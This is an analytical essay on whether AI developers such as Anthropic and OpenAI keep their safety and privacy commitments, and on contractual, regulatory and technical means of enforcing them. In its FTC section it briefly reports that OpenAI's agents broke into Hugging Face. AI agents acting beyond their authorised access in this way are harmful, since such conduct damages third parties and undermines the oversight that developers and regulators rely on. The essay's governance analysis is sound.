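Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He admitted that people could easily have got the impression that the policy was a binding promise.

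The exception was there from the start, but in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic broadened it in the second version, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The broader exception was in a footnote. Some commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* remained unconvinced. One quoted an earlier description of such policies, in which the developer would delay its work "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read this as meaning "unless other groups are not also delaying".

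The old policy's terms therefore allowed the revision. But Williams and Freund observe that many people had thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Anthropic benefited from their trust, perhaps in recruiting staff and certainly in its reputation with policymakers, and later relied on a footnote that most of them had not read.

Anthropic also could have been more direct about the change. It announced the new policy on the day it took effect and gave its reasons at length, but did not say in the announcement that it had dropped its promise to pause. Karnofsky said so in a separate post and called it the biggest change.

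Anthropic had already let a smaller promise lapse. In the 2023 policy, it committed to defining its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. The company began applying the third level in May 2025 but never clearly defined the fourth.

### OpenAI's founding commitments

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Elon Musk, who helped found it and gave it $38 million, sued after it became a large commercial company. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of secretly turning it into a moneymaking business. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had donated without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

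OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying she had been prepared to dismiss them "on the spot". The jury answered only the questions about timing, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

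OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, put this clause at the top of a list of safety demands when the company was negotiating with Microsoft. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* discusses Amodei's account that he later found a provision allowing Microsoft to block any merger, which would have made the promise largely worthless. Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed until a colleague confirmed it. Altman says he does not remember this. If Amodei is right, OpenAI left its public promise in place while giving Microsoft the power to prevent OpenAI from keeping it.

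### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

These cases are all famous, and people wrote about them because something went wrong. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is more systematic. It covers the 15 AI companies that signed eight voluntary commitments with the White House in 2023, and Apple, which joined them in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to attack its models to find weaknesses. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each question where they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest.

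The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Amazon and Meta (both 67%), IBM (53%), and Nvidia and Salesforce (both 50%). Cohere, Palantir, Scale AI, Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI scored between 37% and 47%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Scores varied even more by topic.

| Commitment | Average of all 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
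|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
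| Protecting model weights from theft | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The paper gives Palantir both zero and full marks on this topic, so the average is 17% or 23%, depending on which score is correct. The average for marking AI-generated content is high partly because companies that make no sound or images received full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

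The main limitation is that the study measures what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero. The study also excluded news reports and leaks, so OpenAI could rank first in the same year that Kahn's sources accused it of giving its safety team too little compute. On privacy, Anthropic scored zero and OpenAI earned the point, although in 2024 Anthropic said it did not train on users' data without permission and OpenAI trained on consumers' conversations unless they opted out.

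The researchers also did not compare the companies' behaviour with what they would have done without the commitments. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models could do, but companies might have done this anyway because it is good advertising. The low scores are easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues criticise the commitments as vague and point out that companies did not have to report whether they had kept them, so a company lost little by doing nothing or by acting without disclosing it.

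### Promises kept at a cost

Nobody can calculate from the known cases how often AI developers keep their commitments. Kept commitments rarely make news, so the known cases can overstate the failure rate. Suppose developers break 10 of 100 commitments. If journalists write about eight of the broken ones and two of the kept ones, readers see a failure rate of 80%, when the true rate is 10%. The known cases can also understate the rate, because a company that secretly trains on a customer's data may never be caught.

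A kept promise is also weak evidence of restraint unless the developer had to give something up to keep it.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to its newest model without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold for them. To comply with its policy, it had built filters that check users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous chemical and biological content. This took considerable work, although Anthropic later described the cost as reasonable. It revised the policy before reaching the levels that it expected to cost far more. In the same week that it dropped the promise to pause, it kept its two limits on military use at the risk of losing a large contract, so competitive pressure did not determine all of its decisions.

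Google's weapons pledge also had some effect while it lasted. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It added that it lacked some government certifications the contract required, so it might have lost the bid even without the pledge.

Delayed releases are harder to attribute to a written policy. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights to allow more time for safety tests, then released it about three weeks later. OpenAI had a written framework for testing dangerous capabilities and applied it to this model. But Altman pointed out that weights can't be taken back once released, which is a good reason for care even without a framework.

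According to an August 2026 headline on Fortune's *OpenAI* news page, OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks and announced new security protocols after a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks is a real sacrifice for a company racing to build the strongest models, but the pause doesn't show that past commitments constrained OpenAI. A developer with no safety commitments might also have stopped after a security incident to find out what had gone wrong.

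## What makes a commitment hard to override

A bank that can't rely on a developer's record can ask what the developer would lose by breaking its word. Economists call a promise a credible commitment when others can believe it because the one who made it would lose a lot by breaking it or has no way to break it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, gave an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A kidnapper has second thoughts and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet, but both men know he will have no reason to do so once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess a crime to the kidnapper, or commit one in front of him, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked.

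In Schelling's kidnapping example, the victim saves himself by giving the kidnapper power over him. Schelling thought a company's legal capacity to be sued worked the same way. Nobody would lend money to a company or sign a contract with it if it couldn't be sued, so the company benefits from what sounds like a burden.

The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A company can put up something it would lose by breaking an agreement, much as rulers once exchanged hostages to guarantee a treaty. Ideally, the hostage is valuable to the company but worth little to the other party. If the bank collected a huge deposit whenever the developer breached, for example, it would have a reason to invent breaches. Sending the deposit to charity would avoid this problem.

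Pledges often lack such backing. At the White House on 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments to police themselves. When reporters asked whether the agreement was binding, President Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

Making a promise impossible to break binds a developer with a safety mission more reliably than penalizing a breach. If the developer believes it is preventing a catastrophe, it may accept any penalty, but it can't read an encrypted file without the key. Penalties are still useful, because developers seem to have dropped most of their past pledges under competitive pressure, and a large enough penalty can offset that pressure.

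### What a breach of contract costs

A contract makes a breach costly by letting the injured side claim damages. Suppose the bank pays the developer $2 million a year, and the contract caps damages at one year's fees. Secretly storing the bank's prompts would be worth $1 million to the developer, which could use them to build better filters, and would cost the bank $10 million. The developer can expect to pay

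chance that the bank proves the breach × (the bank's loss or the cap, whichever is smaller)

In the table, the bank's assumed chance of proving the breach is 20% on its own and 70% if it can send in auditors.

| Contract | Chance of proof | Most the developer can owe | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, no audit right | 20% | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| No cap, no audit right | 20% | $10 million | $2 million |
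| Cap and audit right | 70% | $2 million | $1.4 million |
| No cap, with audit right | 70% | $10 million | $7 million |

If the contract caps liability and gives no audit right, the developer gains $600,000 from a breach that does $10 million of harm. Either removing the cap or adding an audit right makes the breach unprofitable. The exception for wilful misconduct in OpenAI's liability cap may therefore be worth more to the bank than a higher cap on liability for ordinary mistakes.

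Suppliers tend to resist audit rights, and large cloud companies usually prefer to show customers a report from an auditor they hired themselves. European banks get some help from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law that has applied since January 2025. It requires banks' contracts for technology that supports critical functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit.

The bank can't simply write an enormous penalty into the contract. US courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, and they refuse to enforce one designed to punish. This limits how credible two companies can make their own promises.

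The bank could protect itself against a sudden change of terms by negotiating a year's notice of any change to data storage and the right to leave without paying the rest of its minimum spend. These clauses would not protect it against a breach it never discovers.

The risk of losing customers may deter developers from breaking commitments more than the risk of paying damages does. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) examines the risks Anthropic had to disclose to investors in the prospectus for its share offering. Anthropic warned that many customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It has also promised suppliers roughly $500 billion for chips and data centres, and must pay most of that money even if it doesn't need the capacity.

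Those fixed bills work a little like Williamson's hostage, since Anthropic would struggle to pay them if a scandal drove customers away. They also increase the temptation to break a promise for money when sales are weak. The June retention rule gives some evidence that Anthropic worries about losing customers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic discusses the data-retention problems of its Fable models in the prospectus. He counts them among the reasons for a difficult third quarter, along with disappointing models and a strong rival.

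### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose promises mislead customers, even if none of them sues. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

On 9 January 2024 the FTC published guidance for companies that sell access to AI models. According to the law firm Hunton, it covered promises made in companies' terms of service, promotional material and online marketplaces. Crowell & Moring's *Need A Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance?* (2024) notes that the FTC also expected companies to disclose every material fact about how they use customers' data. This fills a gap in contract law, because the FTC can act on a false blog post about privacy even if the developer's contract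 excludes the post from its terms.

In a second post, on 13 February, the FTC warned that a company cannot unilaterally abandon the privacy promises under which it collected data, and that quietly updating its policy is not enough, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024). The agency saw a "potential conflict of interest" in companies that need data to build models but have also promised to protect it, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024).

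In 2004 the FTC enforced this principle in a settlement with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course and had rented customers' details to marketers after promising not to. The company had changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it already held. As Mondaq describes the settlement, the company had to stop sharing that data, never again apply policy changes retroactively, and give up the $4,608 it had earned. Under the same principle, a developer may announce that it will store future prompts, but it may not keep old ones that it promised to delete.

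In March 2025, after the change of administration, the FTC removed four years of business guidance from its website, according to a Wired report cited in Raw Story's *Trump admin raises 'serious concerns' with latest mass scrubbing of gov sites*. Bellan (2025), in *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*, names three AI posts that later disappeared, but neither of the 2024 posts on privacy promises is among them. The posts only explained how the agency read the law. The statute and the old settlements remain, although a company may reasonably wonder how eagerly the agency will use them.

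The strongest remedy goes beyond money and requires a company to delete the models it built with users' data. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and told users it would delete their pictures if they closed their accounts. The FTC alleged that Everalbum kept the pictures indefinitely and used some users' photos to develop face-recognition software without proper consent. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

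For a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, such an order would cost far more than damages capped at a year's fees. The cost also grows with the value the developer got from the data. But Everalbum agreed to its order, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could make a company destroy a leading AI model because it broke promises about a small part of the training data. The remedy also threatens a developer less if it only stores the bank's prompts, because it would have to delete only the logs and perhaps a filter.

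Another weakness is that the FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive promise. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of deceiving users about privacy, and Google accepted an order. A year later the agency accused Google of breaking that order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser, and Google paid $22.5 million. The payment was a record at the time, but it equaled roughly four hours of Google's revenue, which was about $50 billion that year.

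The FTC is investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, an official confirmed on 30 September 2026. CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says* reports that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had started the investigation before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The FTC confirmed to CBS News that it subpoenaed both companies in October. The subpoenas mostly concern security incidents and safeguards but also cover marketing material and documents about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

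A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't show that either company deceived anyone. Ferguson also sits on a White House AI task force that, in Engadget's view, is more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulating it. But eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws in mid-October, so a lenient FTC would not remove the whole risk.

### Rules in Europe and California

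In Europe, the GDPR limits what a company may do with personal data even if the company never promised anything. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect data for a stated purpose and may not use it for an incompatible one. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the company has to consider how closely it relates to the old one, what people could expect when they gave the data, how sensitive the data is, and how the new use might affect those people. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

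In the bank's case, the GDPR would normally treat the bank as the controller, the party that decides why and how to use depositors' data. The developer would be a processor, which may use the data only on the bank's documented instructions unless the law requires otherwise. If the developer decided on its own to store prompts and look for attackers, it would become a controller for that purpose and would need its own legal basis. It might have one, because the GDPR allows processing for a "legitimate interest" and recognises network security as an example, but the developer would have to weigh that interest against the depositors' rights.

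A safety mission gives the developer an argument to make to a European regulator, but it doesn't decide the outcome. The GDPR protects only information about people, so a bank's source code and its plans to buy a rival depend on the contract for protection.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about whether they are following the framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

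The law makes it riskier for a developer to ignore a safety pledge that is still on its website. But it doesn't stop the developer from weakening the pledge, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. The law also excuses statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes.

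SB 53 could even make a privacy promise harder to keep. If a developer's framework commits it to monitoring all use of a model for signs of an attack, and its contract with the bank rules out storing prompts, the developer may be unable to keep both promises. The bank should read the framework before signing the contract, because the developer has legal reasons to follow both documents.

### What a public benefit corporation may put before profit

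Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must weigh profit, the public purpose in the charter, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects (CNA, *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*). Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 version of the charter, in which the goal was humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

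A decision to store prompts would surely affect the bank and its depositors materially, so a director who cites the mission in favour of storage has considered only part of what the law requires.

More importantly, the duty to balance these interests gives the company no right to break a contract. The duty governs what directors owe the corporation and its shareholders, and it protects directors if shareholders complain about profit given up for the public good. The bank's contract is with the company, which owes damages for a breach regardless of what its directors considered. If a charter could excuse a breach, any company could escape its contracts by writing a public purpose into its charter.

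Hardly anyone can enforce the mission itself. The company must report on its progress at least once every two years, but the law requires no independent audit. Shareholders can sue the directors only if they hold, alone or as a group, at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it. At the $83 share price of Anthropic's November offering (Anthropic, 2026), about 24,100 shares would have been enough. A bank could afford that, but the lawsuit would be about how the directors balanced interests and wouldn't enforce the bank's contract. Anthropic also told investors that the law protects its directors as long as they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests.

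Anthropic was fairly frank in its offering documents about putting its mission before profit. It warned that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Its seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote them. The company also told investors it could not guarantee that it would achieve its purpose.

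This insulation makes Anthropic less likely to break a promise to a bank for profit, because investors who want quick growth have less power to push it into training on customers' data. But it also weakens one restraint on breaking the promise for safety, because the same investors have less power to stop the founders from damaging the business for the mission. OpenAI's charter goes further by requiring the board to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security.

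Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in its shares, to keep the company to its purpose. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, who must also be approved by a committee that the founders are likely to control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in the report that the trust can't control how directors run the company day to day and may not be able to remove a majority of them.

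The trust's job is also not to represent customers. If the founders wanted to store the bank's prompts for safety, trustees whose duty is to protect the mission might well agree. Such guardians also have a short and poor record. According to a Fortune (2026) article on a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, only three companies have ever had mission guardians with power over investors. Anthropic is one of them. Of the other two, one ended in failure and the other had already had a breakdown.

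A stock-market listing may protect the bank more than the trust does. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in public offering documents, usually without having to prove that the company intended it. A listed developer that falsely described its data practices could owe money to shareholders as well as customers. Gadinis expects investors' questions to bring out much more information about Anthropic, and thinks this could be as powerful as the rest of its structure.

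### Keys, logs and audits

Technical design can prevent a developer from breaking a promise, whereas the law only makes it pay for doing so. One method is to encrypt the stored prompts and leave the key with the bank. The developer then has to ask the bank before it can read them, and if the bank withdraws the key, even a complete copy of the files is unreadable.

Encryption keys held by the customer protect stored text well, but a large model has to work on readable text because methods for computing on encrypted data are still far too slow. The developer's servers therefore hold the customer's prompt in readable form for at least a few seconds, and a dishonest developer could copy it then. This means the keys are good protection against a developer that signs honestly and changes its mind when it sees a danger, but much less protection against one that planned the breach from the start,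 because it could build the copying into its software.

Confidential computing narrows that gap. The developer runs the model on chips that keep data encrypted in memory and prevent even the machine's administrators from reading it. Before sending anything, the bank's software requests a signed fingerprint of the running program from the chip. It releases the key only if this matches the fingerprint of a program that independent experts have inspected. If the developer had added code to save prompts, the fingerprints would differ and the bank's software would send nothing. Apple uses a related design for Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs its larger AI models, and publishes the software so outsiders can inspect it.

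The bank still has to trust the chip's maker and the people who inspected the program. Researchers with physical access to such chips have extracted secrets from them, and a developer that runs its own data centre has that access. But the developer would struggle to present an attack on its own chips as a reasonable reading of the contract, and the engineers who carried out the attack would know they were breaking the contract.

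Another option is to keep the text in the bank's own cloud account, as Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does. The developer then can't quietly extend the storage period or search old prompts for a new purpose, and the bank can block the scanning software at any time. But the developer writes that software, and an alert that is supposed to contain only a category and a severity could also include pieces of the text, so the bank needs to be able to inspect what leaves its account.

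If the developer does hold readable text, an access log can at least record who opened it. A good log makes tampering obvious. Each entry includes a fingerprint computed from its own content and from the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint *n* = *H*(entry *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1)

Here *H* is a function that gives a completely different result after any change to its input. If someone deletes entry 50, every later fingerprint stops matching. Someone with full control of the system could recompute them all, so the developer should send the latest fingerprint to the bank each day. The developer then can't rewrite last week's log without contradicting a number the bank already has. The log still covers only the entrances that the developer connected to it, and an engineer who copies the files through another route leaves no entry.

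Outside auditors can look for such routes and check whether the people who opened files had a good reason, but they usually examine only a sample. Suppose the log shows 10,000 accesses and the auditor checks 60 at random. If 2% of the accesses were improper, the auditor has about a 70% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). If only one access was improper, the chance is 0.6% (60 in 10,000). A sampled audit is quite likely to expose a developer that routinely reads customers' text but very unlikely to catch a single override. To catch one reliably, the auditor would have to check every access to the bank's data, which the bank might reasonably request because its share of the log will be short.

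The developer often pays the auditor too, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer. The bank can reduce this problem by choosing the auditor or insisting that the auditor report to both sides.

### When a court overrides the promise

A court can order a developer to break a commitment that it wants to keep. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the newspaper and other publishers feared that OpenAI was deleting conversations that showed ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output data that it would otherwise delete, until the court told it to stop.

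OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order required OpenAI to keep them for users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and for API customers without zero data retention. Someone who deleted a conversation about a divorce or an illness that May would have expected it to be gone by the end of June, but OpenAI was keeping it for a lawsuit that didn't involve them. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

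The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). ZDR customers normally had no stored data to preserve. A promise not to store data is harder to override than a promise to delete it, because a court can stop a deletion much more easily than it can recover text that nobody kept.

In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order and to continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In a separate dispute over evidence, Wang ordered the company in November to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

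OpenAI acted because the law required it to, and its policies had an exception for legal duties, so this was not an override. The result was still much the same for anyone who had trusted the delete button. The bank would run a similar risk under Anthropic's 30-day rule, because a court order could extend storage well beyond 30 days. If the bank kept the text in its own account, a court could still demand it, but the order would normally go to the bank, whose lawyers could contest it before anyone else read a prompt.

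## When overriding a commitment could be justified

OpenAI kept deleted chats in 2025 because a judge ordered it to. A developer that breaks a promise on its own judgement has no such order, but others who hold confidential information have faced the same problem. The law lets therapists, email companies and hospitals use or disclose some of that information in an emergency.

### Emergency exceptions in other fields

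In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and in October Poddar killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that if a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient makes a serious threat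 against a reasonably identifiable victim.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars US email and online storage companies from voluntarily giving the government the contents of their customers' messages. In 2001, Congress added an emergency exception for companies that reasonably believed there was an "immediate" danger of death or serious injury. About a year later, Congress removed the word "immediate" and required only that the belief be held in good faith. The exception allows companies to disclose messages but doesn't require them to.

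Under the GDPR, an organisation may process personal data when necessary to protect someone's vital interests, meaning those essential for life. The usual example is a hospital looking up an unconscious patient's records. An organisation should rely on this ground to protect someone other than the person the data describes only if no other ground clearly applies.

| Exception | Who may act | How close the danger must be | What they may disclose |
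|---|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff* duty | The patient's therapist | Serious, but not necessarily imminent | Enough to protect the victim, as discreetly as possible |
| Stored Communications Act | The company that provides the service | An emergency that leaves no time for delay | Messages and records that relate to the emergency, to a government body only |
| GDPR vital interests | Any organisation that decides how to use the data | No fixed time, but a life must be at stake | Only the data necessary to protect that life |

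The developer in the bank example would struggle to use any of these exceptions. All three concern physical harm, so stealing from bank accounts would not qualify, and the developer would have to argue that a collapse of the payment system endangers lives. The two American exceptions also cover only information already held. The ruling allowed Poddar's psychologist to disclose what he had heard but gave him no right to start recording his other patients.

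An exception to confidentiality can also do harm. William Clark, a dissenting judge in *Tarasoff*, predicted that patients would avoid treatment if therapists might report them, and that violence would increase. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states that had introduced duties to warn at different times, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. States differ in many other ways, so the figure is uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting improves safety.

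### OpenAI's referrals to the police

OpenAI has adopted an exception much like the one in the Stored Communications Act. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) says it will disclose user data without legal process only if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the data is necessary to prevent this. Officials who make emergency requests must explain why there is no time to get a court order. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026 it received 28, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

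OpenAI also reports people to the police on its own initiative. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context and pass the most serious cases on for deeper investigation. OpenAI makes a report if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The company had considered telling the police but decided that the account didn't meet its threshold for doing so, and it contacted them only after the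 shooting. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

On 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its reporting criteria more flexible over the previous months. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would report them. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The letter also disclosed that the killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

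OpenAI's published standard still contains the words "imminent and credible". Under that wording, OpenAI did not refer the account to the police in June 2025 but would have done so by February 2026, so users can't tell from the wording where the threshold for referral is. The public also can't tell whether that threshold is right. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027.

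It is also uncertain whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Castanet reports that police had already visited the killer's home several times over mental health concerns. British Columbia's government is suing OpenAI for not alerting the police. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) warns against assuming that one report would certainly have changed the outcome.

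### Six conditions for an override

OpenAI's referrals rest on a published exception, but an override is not covered by any exception, and the customer never agreed to it. The rules in other fields still suggest what a developer should have to show before it breaks a promise for safety reasons.

The danger should be specific and imminent. The developer should be able to say who is at risk, from what kind of attack, and which account is involved, so that an outsider can check. This requirement rules out breaking a commitment for a tiny reduction in the risk of a speculative catastrophe, which would otherwise pass the threshold in threshold deontology. But a danger that builds slowly may never look imminent. If thousands of people each get a little closer to making a dangerous virus, there is no single day when the emergency begins, and it may be too late to act by the time one of them is ready.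 Even at Tumbler Ridge, about eight months passed between the ban and the shooting.

A better test of imminence is whether the last good chance to prevent the harm will pass before the developer can get consent, a court order or new terms. A killing planned for next month could meet this test if the planner is about to disappear. A danger that builds over years usually leaves time to change the terms openly, in which case the developer should change them. The test can still be abused, since a company that thinks it is in a race may believe every year that this is the last chance.

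The developer should also have no less intrusive option. The developer in the bank example does not meet this condition, because it can telephone the bank's head of security. It seems enough to require the developer to rule out the alternatives that a competent outsider would think of in the time available, with a written note of why each would not work. A stricter test would be open to the objections that nobody ever proves that every alternative would fail, and that trying them takes time. An alternative counts only if it works in practice. Banning the Tumbler Ridge account was much less intrusive than calling the police, but the killer got round the ban with a new account.

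If the developer does break the promise, it should choose the smallest departure that works, such as storing one account's prompts for two days and letting one person read them. With such a narrow search, the developer might break the promise and still miss the attack, because a security team that needs to compare weeks of traffic can't know beforehand which day matters. But the team can widen the search in stages, starting with the account whose password was stolen, and justify each stage separately.

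Prompt disclosure is harder, because telling the customer can defeat the purpose of overriding the commitment. If the thief reads the bank's email, he will see any warning sent there. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI normally tells users before it hands over their data, but may withhold notice in an emergency where notice could cause danger. The policy sets no deadline for telling them afterwards. A developer that delays disclosure should set a deadline at the start and immediately tell somebody outside the company, perhaps a judge or a regulator. Otherwise the delay can easily become permanent, since admitting a breach will rarely be convenient.

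That outsider could also review the decision independently, ideally before the breach and otherwise within days. One reason for this review is the unilateralist's curse, since a second judge with different interests would have to make the same mistake. Staff who answer to the same managers are a poor substitute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a political strategist, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the company's reviewers did their job, but the public relations risk determined the decision.

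Independent review faces two practical objections. Hardly anyone outside the developers understands the evidence well enough to judge it overnight, and showing reviewers the customer's text breaches confidentiality a second time. In urgent cases, review may be possible only afterwards. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* reports that the Canadian AI Safety Institute was reviewing OpenAI's practices in September, more than seven months after the shooting. A later review can improve future decisions, but it doesn't help anyone harmed by the original one.

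Finally, the developer should accept the legal consequences. Martin Luther King wrote from Birmingham jail in 1963 that a person who breaks an unjust law must do it openly and be willing to accept the penalty. For a developer, this would mean admitting the breach, keeping the evidence, and compensating the bank for its full loss, even where a liability cap would let it pay less.

A rich company can afford to make that payment and break commitments whenever it likes, while a small one may keep a promise it ought to break because it can't afford to pay. Lawmakers who want people to act in emergencies often protect them from liability instead, as US law does for email companies that disclose messages in good faith. This protection makes sense once a legislature has decided which emergencies count, but if the developer alone has decided, the bank shouldn't have to bear the resulting losses.

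### Exceptions written in advance

If a developer can foresee an emergency, it can write an exception into the contract instead of overriding the contract later. A customer such as a bank can then object to the wording, ask for a lower price or keep its most sensitive files elsewhere. The developer also has to define the emergency in advance, without time pressure. Nobody can foresee every emergency, and attackers can read the exception too, but these seem smaller problems than leaving a security team to invent a rule during the emergency.

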